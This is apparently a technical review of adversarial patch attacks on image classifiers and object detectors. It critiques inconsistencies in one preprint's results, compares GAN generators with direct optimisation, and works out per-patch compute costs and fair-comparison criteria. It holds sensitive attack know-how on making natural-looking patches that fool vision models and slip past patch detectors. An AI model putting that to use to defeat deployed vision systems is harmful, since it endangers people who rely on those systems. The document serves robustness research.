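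| Swin-B/16 | 64 px | 81.93 / 62.88 | 19.61 / 11.5 | 99.83 / 99.83 |

The abstract's claim is true for the larger patch with Grad-CAM placement, where both rates exceed 99% on all six models. With the smaller patch, only DenseNet-121 and Swin-B/16 exceed 99%. ViT-B/32 falls to 33.39%, from 98.01% with the patch in the centre.

The way ViT-B/32 divides the image may explain this result, though that is a guess, since the preprint doesn't discuss it. The model cuts the image into tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, and a 32-pixel patch in the exact centre fills one tile. A patch centred on a Grad-CAM peak could be misaligned with the tiles by a pixel or more, and Shao noted that a one-pixel shift could break earlier attacks on transformers.

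The traffic-sign tests used three vision transformers fine-tuned on GTSRB, with accuracies of about 99% or higher before the attack:

| Model | Patch | Centre | Random position | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 32 px | 41.51 / 29.04 | 1.30 / 0.97 | 89.54 / 80.12 |
| ViT-B/32 | 32 px | 95.09 / 78.57 | 11.08 / 2.92 | 97.12 / 93.65 |
| ViT-L/14 | 32 px | 56.02 / 51.13 | 13.87 / 0.04 | 90.89 / 88.21 |
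| ViT-B/16 | 64 px | 77.01 / 24.67 | 3.71 / 2.04 | 98.51 / 90.31 |
| ViT-B/32 | 64 px | 93.21 / 91.12 | 36.25 / 4.24 | 94.96 / 93.12 |
| ViT-L/14 | 64 px | 96.26 / 95.42 | 13.65 / 0.00 | 97.02 / 96.89 |

No result here reaches 99%. It is also unclear which ResNet-50 produced the Grad-CAM maps. An ImageNet network has no output for "speed limit 30", so a map for that class needs a network trained on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues retrained their Grad-CAM network for each dataset when they built PS-GAN, but Kazoom and colleagues don't mention doing so.

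Across the two tables, Grad-CAM placement gives the highest attack success rate in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and patch size. This is good evidence for the placement method if the figures are right, but some of them look wrong. The random-position figures for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 with the smaller ImageNet patch are identical to two decimals, which suggests a copying error. Enlarging the centred patch lowers success on DenseNet-121, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 by 12 to 17 points, although a larger patch normally works at least as well.

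The placement effect is also surprisingly large. With the 64-pixel patch on ResNet-50, target-class success falls from 99.28% at the Grad-CAM peak to 5.63% at a random position, even though the peaks differ from photograph to photograph and so training already exposes the patch to various positions. Peaks may cluster near the middle of the image, where photographers tend to put their subjects. That could help explain the drop at random positions, but not why success is also much lower at the centre than at the peak.

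The attack is also better suited to digital images than to printed patches because it has to find the peak in each photograph. The training algorithm includes no random rotation or scaling, and Kazoom and colleagues leave physical tests to future work.

### Two definitions for each success rate

In the main text, Kazoom and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of patched images that the victim model assigns to the target class, and target-class success as the share of generated patches that a classifier assigns to the target class when given the patch alone. In the appendix, they instead define the attack success rate as the share of images that receive any wrong label, and target-class success as the share that receive the target label.

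The main text defines target-class success using the patch shown alone, but the tables report a rate that varies with the patch's placement in the photograph. Placement could affect the rate for a patch shown alone only if a separate generator was trained for each placement. The two rates also rise and fall together, as one would expect if both were measured on the same patched images.

The appendix's definition of the attack success rate also conflicts with the table. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 25% of ImageNet photographs without a patch, but the table lists a rate of only 4.75% for the centred patch. Under the appendix's definition, the patch would have corrected most of the classifier's mistakes. Kazoom and colleagues probably counted only images that the victim had classified correctly before the attack. The two rates would then be ordinary untargeted and targeted success rates.

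On that reading, their headline result is impossible. In their comparison with earlier attacks, they report an attack success rate of 99.83% and a target-class success of 99.98% for their own method. An image given the target label is misclassified unless it really shows the target class. Only 50 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 0.1%, show any given class, so target-class success can exceed the attack success rate by at most 0.1 points, but the reported gap is 0.15. The headline most likely mixes results from two models, because the main table lists 99.83% as the attack success rate on Swin-B/16 and 99.98% as the target-class success on ViT-B/16.

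The appendix's patch-size test has a similar mix-up. It lists "ResNet" at 64 pixels with 99.99% and 99.98%, but the main table gives those figures for ViT-B/16 and lists ResNet-50 at 99.98% and 99.28%. These errors barely change the result, but they make it harder to trust figures that readers can't check against another table.

### A conditional GAN without a discriminator

Kazoom and colleagues' algorithm has no discriminator, and none of its three losses compares generated patches with real images as a group. Vax-a-Net and G-Patch called the classifier a discriminator, but this algorithm gives no component that name. GANs usually train the generator to produce realistic images, whereas this one trains it to produce patches that resemble the seed.

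Kazoom and colleagues also write that the generator "consumes a real input image" and produces a patch conditioned on the target class. In the algorithm, G receives only the seed patch. The photograph affects where the patch goes, and both the photograph and the target class affect the loss, but neither is an input to G. The seed may be the "real input image" they mean, and it could be called a condition, as with PS-GAN, but G still receives no input that specifies the target class.

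The algorithm includes no random noise, so the same seed and weights always give the same patch. "Context-aware" therefore describes the patch's position, not its pixels. Each new target requires retraining G.

In the preprint's opening figure, Kazoom and colleagues alter a seed labelled "dog" to produce "elephant" in one example and "theatre" in another. If both examples use the same picture of a dog, a network that receives only the seed can't produce both patches, so they must have trained two networks or given G a class input that the algorithm omits.

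Training G with a single seed and a single target amounts to optimising one patch through a network, as in G-Patch, so the attacker loses the main practical advantage of a patch generator.

### Which model supplied the adversarial loss

Grad-CAM and L_perc use models that the attacker holds, and L_patch needs no model apart from G. The black-box claim therefore depends on L_adv, but the algorithm doesn't specify which model computes P(t | x'). The preprint's loss formula writes this probability as p_φ, and φ elsewhere stands for the VGG16 features. Read literally, this means that VGG16 supplied the loss, but the subscript may be a slip.

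Most of the evidence suggests that the generator was trained against the victim models themselves. In the introduction, Kazoom and colleagues describe "an adversarial loss that maximizes the victim's predicted probability of the target class". They also write that all victim models stay frozen while the generator trains, which would hardly matter if the victims weren't used in training.

The 2026 supplement strengthens this reading. In a new analysis of training stability, Kazoom and colleagues compute the gradient of L_adv through a classifier f. They also use f for the classifier on which they measure success, whereas the preprint calls the surrogate f_s. They attribute the noise in the updates to the random choice of images in each batch and include no error from estimating gradients through queries.

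The stability analysis also has weaknesses. It bounds the gradient of L_adv by 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability the classifier can output, but the gradient also depends on how quickly the classifier's output probability changes with the pixels. The analysis also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped near the solution, which comes close to assuming the convergence it is meant to explain.

Kazoom and colleagues repeatedly describe the attack as needing no gradients from the victim. Most of these statements are about the patch's position, and they are correct for every victim except ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is also the surrogate used to place the patch, so if the surrogate and the victim share weights, the attacker already has the victim's gradients. But in the introduction, the researchers also claim high success "without any victim-model fine-tuning or additional gradient access", which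 seems to cover the whole attack. The pipeline diagram labels only the Grad-CAM step as backpropagation.

If Kazoom and colleagues trained the generator with the victim's gradients, the attack is semi-white-box, like PS-GAN and G-Patch. The results on six architectures would then show that the method works on each model when trained through that model, but not that one patch fools all six. The paper doesn't report a test of a patch trained through one model and used on another.

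If the ResNet-50 surrogate supplied the loss instead, the attack is transfer-only and its results are remarkable, but also very strange. With the smaller patch in the centre, target-class success is 0.00% on ResNet-50, 90.46% on DenseNet-121 and 95.73% on ViT-B/16. The patch would have failed completely on the model used to train it and succeeded on models not used in training. Grad-CAM placement shows no advantage for ResNet-50 either, since the 64-pixel patch has its lowest target-class success on that model. VGG16 is harder to rule out because it isn't among the victim models. But a patch trained on VGG16 alone that reached 99.9% on vision transformers would exceed every targeted transfer result described so far, including those for attacks that alter the whole image.

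An attacker could also estimate the gradient from the victim's outputs, as *BB-Patch* does in what it calls "a true black-box setting". The victim is needed only to estimate the gradient for the patch's pixels, so Kazoom and colleagues could in principle have trained their generator this way. A 64 × 64-pixel patch has 12,288 colour values. With 110 candidates per step, as in *Patch of Invisibility*, the estimate would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 to the true gradient, compared with 0.69 for a latent space of 120 dimensions. At 110 queries per photograph, one pass over 50,000 photographs would take 5.5 million queries.

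The preprint describes no gradient estimator and gives no number of candidates or query limit. The only hint that the attack uses queries is that the preprint lists "black-box evaluations" among the reasons a run takes up to 24 hours, and these could be tests of the finished patch. A query-based attack would be black-box, but calling it strictly black-box would require stating how many queries it needs and whether the victim model must return confidence scores.

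Training through the victim is therefore the most likely reading, though the text is ambiguous. The code would resolve this, but Kazoom and colleagues' page in the workshop proceedings links to the paper and a supplement but no code, and there appears to be no public repository. Anyone trying to replicate the attack would have to guess the source of the adversarial loss, the weights λ₁ and λ₂, the seeds and the targets.

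### The ablation, its correction and the seed patch

An ablation removes parts of a method to measure what each contributes. The preprint's ablation doesn't name its victim, but the accuracy before the attack is 77.90%, which matches ViT-B/16 in the 64-pixel tests. Kazoom and colleagues changed the results for the full loss in the 2026 supplement. Each cell again gives the attack success rate and then target-class success:

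| Losses in training | Centre | Random position | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_adv only | 75.62 / 72.48 | 74.35 / 70.19 | 73.84 / 71.55 |
| L_adv and L_patch | 74.85 / 73.92 | 72.14 / 70.68 | 75.73 / 74.11 |
| L_adv and L_perc | 75.44 / 74.32 | 73.61 / 72.48 | 74.92 / 75.21 |
| L_patch only | 40.17 / 15.23 | 35.54 / 14.87 | 42.26 / 18.14 |
| L_perc only | 45.28 / 20.37 | 38.46 / 12.18 | 47.93 / 21.57 |
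| L_patch and L_perc | 52.13 / 25.47 | 48.02 / 22.36 | 55.67 / 29.08 |
| All three, 2025 preprint | 99.89 / 99.88 | 97.91 / 97.91 | 99.99 / 99.98 |
| All three, 2026 supplement | 79.89 / 53.88 | 57.91 / 47.91 | 99.99 / 99.98 |

For the full loss with a random position, the attack success rate is 97.91% in the preprint's ablation, 87.91% in its main table and 57.91% in the supplement. For the centre, the supplement's figures now agree with the preprint's main table. The Grad-CAM figures are the same everywhere. The supplement's text didn't change with the table and still gives at least 99.89% "across patch placements".

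The correction also weakens Kazoom and colleagues' conclusion that the three losses are highly complementary. In the supplement's figures, adding both resemblance losses to L_adv raises target-class success from 71.55% to 99.98% for patches placed with Grad-CAM, but lowers it from 72.48% to 53.88% for patches in the centre and from 70.19% to 47.91% for patches at random positions.

Even the gain under Grad-CAM needs an explanation, because the resemblance losses pull the patch towards the seed and away from whatever fools the classifier best. If training always found the best solution, training on L_adv alone would reach an adversarial loss at least as low as training on the full objective. Kazoom and colleagues suggest that the resemblance losses stabilise training, which is possible, but they report no repeated runs to support it. In PS-GAN, enforcing resemblance made the attack weaker.

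The targeted rates in the rows without L_adv seem too high. L_patch and L_perc contain neither the victim nor the target class, and both reach zero when G returns the seed unchanged, so training with them alone should be about the same as pasting the seed onto the photograph. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an unrelated seed should produce the chosen target very rarely. Yet with Grad-CAM placement, the targeted rate is 18.14% with L_patch, 21.57% with L_perc and 29.08% with both.

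The seeds may have looked like their targets. If the seed for the target "toaster" is a picture of a toaster, a classifier that outputs "toaster" is partly right. The opening figure pairs a dog with "elephant" and a vest with "monarch butterfly", which suggests otherwise, but Kazoom and colleagues don't list the seeds and targets used in the ablation. Training may also have stopped before G learned to copy the seed. All three objectives have the same best solution, so the gap between 18% and 29% must come from incomplete training or from variation between runs.

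If the ablation figures are right, the seed accounts for only part of the 99.98%, and L_adv provides most of it. Kazoom and colleagues didn't test the unaltered seed patch, a control that Liu and colleagues included for PS-GAN. They argue that the fall in accuracy on traffic signs is "solely due to the adversarial patches" because accuracy before the attack stayed the same. But a frozen model's accuracy on clean images can't change, and the comparison doesn't show how much an ordinary picture in the same place would lower accuracy.

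### The comparison with earlier attacks

Kazoom and colleagues compare their method with seven others, all with 64-pixel patches. TnT is an earlier method for natural-looking patches, and VRAP is the method of Wang and Wang. The labels are Kazoom and colleagues' own:

| Attack | Access | Realistic | Attack success rate | Target-class success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' method | White-box | No | 20.91% | 11.31% |
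| LaVAN | White-box | No | 80.13% | 77.51% |
| PatchAttack | Black-box | No | 98.13% | 97.60% |
| TnT | White-box | Yes | 94.71% | 94.61% |
| VRAP (untargeted) | White-box | No | 94.35% | Not given |
| PS-GAN | Black-box | No | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| G-Patch | Black-box | Yes | 94.61% | 94.57% |
| Kazoom and colleagues' method | Black-box | Yes | 99.83% | 99.98% |

Two of the four attacks labeled "black-box" trained their generators through the victim model. The label has some basis for PS-GAN, because Liu and colleagues tested it in "semi-whitebox and black-box settings", but G-Patch has no such test. If Kazoom and colleagues consider G-Patch black-box, they may well use the word in the same sense for their own method.

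PS-GAN is also untargeted, so its target-class success of 95.0% can't come from its original paper. The realism labels are also puzzling, because PS-GAN and VRAP are labeled "no" although both were designed to look natural, while G-Patch is labeled "yes" although nothing in its training rewards a natural appearance. Kazoom and colleagues call a patch realistic if at least eight of ten people judge that it blends into the scene. They don't report the ratings or how many patches people judged, and they mention SSIM and LPIPS, two standard measures of image similarity, without giving values.

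The success rates are hard to interpret because the authors don't name the victim model in the comparison or say whether they reran the earlier attacks. Brown and colleagues' method gets 11.31% here with patches covering 8% of the image, while Gittings and colleagues measured 88% to 91% with patches covering 10%. A difference that large probably comes more from the set-up than from the patch size. G-Patch's 94.57% is well above the 69.6% that Shao measured on ViT-B/16 with 64-pixel patches and slightly below the 96.8% on Swin-B/16.

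PatchAttack, the clearest black-box baseline in the table, reaches 97.60%. The new method's advantage over it is about two points and a more natural appearance, and the comparison doesn't include query counts for either method. The table omits IAP, which also makes targeted attacks with patches that people rarely notice, although Dutta and Zhang published it two months before the preprint.

Shao's G-Patch may be the most useful comparison if both systems trained through the victim. On ViT-B/16, G-Patch reached the target in 69.6% of cases with patches at random positions. For random positions, the preprint's main table gives Kazoom and colleagues' method, whose patches must also resemble their seed, only 57.91%. Their method reached 99.98% on ViT-B/16 with patches the same size as G-Patch's, but those patches were not placed at random, so the higher rate doesn't show an improvement over G-Patch.

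## Generators and direct optimisation compared on one task, and the cost per patch

Most comparisons between generators and direct optimisation change the victim, the patch size or the placement along with the method, so it is hard to tell how much the generator contributes. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) comes closest to a controlled test. In it, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner made patches in three ways for the same detector and photographs.

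### Three ways to hide nearby objects

The detector was YOLOv3, and the photographs came from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Each patch stayed at a fixed position and had to make the detector miss the objects around it as well as any it covered. The loss compares the detector's output with an empty list of objects, so lowering it removes detections. Direct optimisation lowers this loss, L, by changing the patch's pixels, and the search in a pretrained GAN does so by changing only the latent vector z. The third method trains the GAN's weights W together with z:

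min_{W,z}  L(G_W(z)) + L_GAN(W)

All three use YOLOv3's own gradients, so the whole comparison is white-box.

For the pretrained search, Pavlitskaya and colleagues used BigGAN and DCGAN, a smaller network they trained on 1,385 pictures of flowers. They used only DCGAN for the joint training because training BigGAN takes too much computation.

The experiments began with a single photograph. Direct optimisation with an 80-by-80-pixel patch removed every detection after 5,000 rounds at a learning rate (step size) of 0.5, but not after 15,000 rounds at 0.01 or 0.02. In the pretrained search, the patches darkened as training went on, and BigGAN's turned completely black. Blending in random values, called a latent shift, reduced this problem, as did varying the patch's brightness, contrast and noise. Joint training produced recognisable flowers only when the detector's loss updated the generator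 as well as its input. Another version hid more of the nearby objects, but its patches no longer looked like flowers.

They then trained reusable patches on 1,101 photographs and tested them on 45 others. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), which averages over object classes, and average precision for people. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Patch | mAP | People | Appearance, as the researchers judged it |
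|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 80.3% | |
| Plain black square | 4.2% | 55.2% | |
| Direct optimisation | 3.4% | 28.4% | Conspicuous |
| BigGAN, latent shift | 3.8% | 41.8% | Among the most natural |
| BigGAN, varied brightness and contrast | 4.4% | 39.3% | Among the most natural |
| BigGAN, second patch with the same description | 4.1% | 32.0% | Among the most natural |
| DCGAN, varied brightness and contrast | 3.8% | 41.2% | No longer recognisable as a flower |
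| DCGAN trained with the patch | 3.9% | 46.0% | Not described for this test |
| Hu and colleagues' GAN search | 3.8% | 40.4% | Less natural than BigGAN's |

mAP barely distinguishes the methods, because a black square already lowers it from 43.8% to 4.2% and no attack lowers it by more than another percentage point. The scores for people separate the methods much better, and they show that direct optimisation made the strongest patch and joint training the weakest.

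The lead over the best BigGAN patch is only 3.6 points, though, which is too small to settle with 45 photographs. The two BigGAN patches with the same description differ by 7.3 points. The ranking of the GAN methods also depends on the measure. Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude from mAP that the DCGAN patches were stronger than BigGAN's, but against people the better BigGAN patch beat both DCGAN patches by at least 9 points. BigGAN's patches also had four times the area, at 128 by 128 pixels compared with 64 by 64 for DCGAN's. The size of the directly optimised patch in this test is unclear.

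Better tuning might have widened direct optimisation's lead. All the reusable patches were optimised with a learning rate of 0.01, which had been too low to clear a single photograph with the 80-pixel patch.

The paper also claims that the directly optimised patches suppressed every detection in the test photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the average precision of 28.4% in its table. A detector that found nobody would have an average precision of 0%. Perhaps the researchers looked only at confident detections, while average precision also counts less confident ones.

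This is reasonable evidence that making a patch look natural weakens the attack somewhat when the attacker has the victim's gradients. YOLOv3 was the only detector tested, so the results don't show whether the patches transfer to other detectors. None of the methods trained one generator to make patches for many targets or seeds, since even the joint training was meant to produce a single patch.

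### Newer comparisons

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a trained patch generator with direct optimisation under matched conditions and on unseen victim models. Two recent comparisons cover part of the question.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) includes patches from 13 attacks, trained with full access to 11 detectors. Without a defence, average precision for people was 33.9% under AdvPatch and 36.6% under T-SEA, which both optimise pixels directly. It was 73.5% under Hu and colleagues' GAN search and 71.2% under an attack that uses a diffusion model. TC-EGA, listed in the benchmark as generator-based but designed for clothing textures, fell in between at 44.4%. These averages may cover different detectors, because the benchmark has only 94 patches and 13 attacks on 11 detectors would give at least 143.

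The benchmark also showed that defences helped less against natural-looking patches. NAPGuard, which detects patches, raised average precision by 40.5 points against AdvPatch and by 7.8 points against the GAN search. However, the GAN patches did less damage without the defence, and average precision with NAPGuard was still higher against them (81.3%) than against AdvPatch (74.4%).

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares AdvPatch with what appears to be the same GAN search on eight detectors. AdvPatch was stronger on all eight and left an average of 16.6%, compared with 23.9% for the GAN search. Yan and colleagues describe their threat model as black-box, but their own attack's scores in this comparison are identical to those for patches trained and tested on the same detector. They may also have copied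 some baseline figures instead of rerunning the attacks, since the GAN search's 12.06% on YOLOv2 matches the result Hu and colleagues published in 2021.

Direct optimisation did better in all three comparisons, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. AdvPatch beat the GAN search by about 7 points in one comparison and 40 in another. The comparisons also cover searches in ready-made GANs far more than trained generators, so generators like PS-GAN's could do better or worse.

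### Paying once for many patches

The stronger argument for a trained generator is that it takes less computation per patch when many patches are needed. Direct optimisation starts again for every new patch, whereas a generator needs one long training run and then a single forward pass per patch. Spreading the training computation over many outputs is called amortisation. *GENADA* (2026), which attacks time-series models rather than image models, makes the same argument for attacks that need many restarts or candidates.

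Let s be whatever changes from one patch to the next, such as the target class, the seed patch or the photograph. The two methods solve different problems:

Direct optimisation:  min_p  L(p, s), separately for each s

Generator:  min_W  E_s [ L(G_W(s), s) ]

For any s, the generator's patch can't have a lower loss than the best possible patch. The average shortfall, called the amortisation gap, is therefore never negative:

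E_s [ L(G_W(s), s) ] - E_s [ min_p L(p, s) ] ≥ 0

Suppose a patch has one pixel and the generator has one weight w, so that it outputs w × s for input s. The best pixel value is 0.6 for s = 1 and 0.8 for s = 2. No single w gives both. The total squared error is smallest at w = 0.44, where the generator outputs 0.44 and 0.88. Real generators have far more weights, so their outputs can be much closer to the best values, but Yang and colleagues saw the same kind of conflict when one network had to handle up to 200 target classes.

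The inequality compares the generator with the best possible patch, which gradient descent may not find. A generator can therefore beat direct optimisation in practice, as the looser version of PS-GAN may have done on traffic signs. The inequality also applies only to the model that supplies the loss, so it doesn't limit how well a generator's patches transfer to other models.

An attacker can also combine the methods by starting a short run of direct optimisation from the generator's patch. This keeps much of the speed and may close part of the gap, but it can overfit the patch to a surrogate if the run uses one.

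### The break-even number

Liu and colleagues measured how long PS-GAN and two direct methods took to produce one patch:

| Method | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PS-GAN | 0.106 s | 0.111 s |
| Brown and colleagues' method | 61.2 s | 72.3 s |
| LaVAN | 65.4 s | 81.5 s |

PS-GAN is about 580 to 730 times as fast by this measure, but this excludes the generator's training time. Liu and colleagues trained it on a cluster of Tesla K80 graphics cards and don't report how long that took.

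Training pays off once the time it saves on patches equals the time it took. If N is the number of patches at which this happens, then

N = training time / (optimisation time - generation time)

Kazoom and colleagues give 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds, as the upper figure for a full run of their system. With PS-GAN's timings on GTSRB, this gives

N = 86,400 / (61.2 - 0.106) ≈ 1,400

compared with Brown and colleagues' method, and about 1,300 compared with LaVAN.

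These numbers are only illustrative because they combine two systems on different hardware. The 24 hours are for a single RTX 4090, a much newer card than the K80, and include Grad-CAM and evaluation as well as training. If either method could produce a patch ten times as fast on the newer card, N would rise to about 14,000. If training alone took 6 of the 24 hours, the original N would fall to about 350.

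The task can matter even more than the hardware. In *IPG*, directly optimising one patch against a YOLOv5 detector took 49.4 hours on an RTX 4090. Training a generator through the same detector would probably take much longer than a day, so using a one-day training time from another task could wrongly suggest that the generator saves time from its first patch. The two times in the formula therefore have to come from the same task.

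Direct optimisation can also be made faster. *IPG* optimises a patch on a small random sample of images, saves it, and continues from it with a new sample. This produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or 4.5 hours each, about eleven times as fast as before. The average success rate fell only from 66.9% to 60.0%. Compared with this method, a generator would need to make about eleven times as many patches before it saved time overall.

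The generator must also be able to make all N patches without retraining. PS-GAN can take a new doodle, and Vax-a-Net's generator can take any of its ten target classes. Kazoom and colleagues' generator must be retrained for each new target, so it never saves computation over direct optimisation for an attacker who wants one patch per target.

### Who needs 1,400 patches?

An attacker with one target class and one kind of sticker needs only one universal patch, which works on any photograph and can be reprinted at almost no cost. With the timings above, direct optimisation would produce that patch in about a minute, while using a generator would take about a day. In that day, the attacker could instead run direct optimisation about 1,400 times from different starting points and keep the patch that worked best on a surrogate held out of the training. Optimising one patch for each of ImageNet's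 1,000 classes would take only 17 hours at 61.2 seconds each. A generator would not save time in either case, but it might still be worthwhile if its patches looked more natural or transferred better.

Adversarial training, by contrast, needs new patches throughout. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so a new patch for every batch of 64 means 20,000 patches in one pass. These would take 14 days at 61.2 seconds each and 35 minutes at 0.106 seconds each. The generator also has to keep learning as the classifier changes, which adds to the time required, but Vax-a-Net shows that this is practical.

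Defenders can also optimise new patches less often. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternates between optimising patches against a YOLOv10 detector and training the detector to resist them. Patches from later rounds were stronger and still harmed the hardened detectors. This suggests that a few rounds are not enough for full protection, and running many more would take a lot of computation because the patches are optimised directly.

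Large robustness tests could also benefit from a generator. A test with 1,000 target classes and ten seeds per class would need 10,000 patches, which would take a week to optimise directly. A generator that covered all the classes would produce them in 18 minutes, after a day of training. But if the generator's patches are weaker than directly optimised ones, the test will make the model look more robust than it is. It would be sensible to optimise a small sample directly and measure the difference.

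For both uses, variety matters as much as the number of patches. A generator that makes 10,000 nearly identical patches gives a defender little more than one patch would. Similarly, *IPG* argues that patches made by direct optimisation tend to converge on the same weaknesses.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The 2025 benchmark notes that inconsistent parameters and patch placement make studies hard to compare. A fair test of whether generators transfer better than direct optimisation would need to control at least seven things:

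- Both methods should get their gradients from the same surrogates, with the same training images and preprocessing.
- The patches should cover the same area, because success can rise steeply with size, as it did for G-Patch.
- Placement should follow the same rule. If the generator's patches go to the peak of a Grad-CAM map, the directly optimised ones should too, both in training and in the test.
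- The target classes should be the same, and there should be many of them, because some are much easier to reach than others.
- If the generator's patches have to resemble a seed, direct optimisation should start from that seed and obey the same limit. Otherwise, neither method should have such a limit.
- Both methods should get the same total computation, including the generator's training and any tuning. Since the answer depends on how many patches the attacker wants, the test should report results for one patch, for a hundred and for several thousand.
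- The victims should be unseen models of several architectures, and researchers should use them only for the final test, not to pick the best patch or training epoch.

The 2022 comparison used the same detector, photographs and patch position throughout, but its GAN patches came in two sizes and it tested no unseen victim models. Such tests should always include a black square, as this one did, and the unaltered seed patch when there is one. Researchers should also repeat each training run, since two BigGAN patches with the same description differed by more than 7 points.
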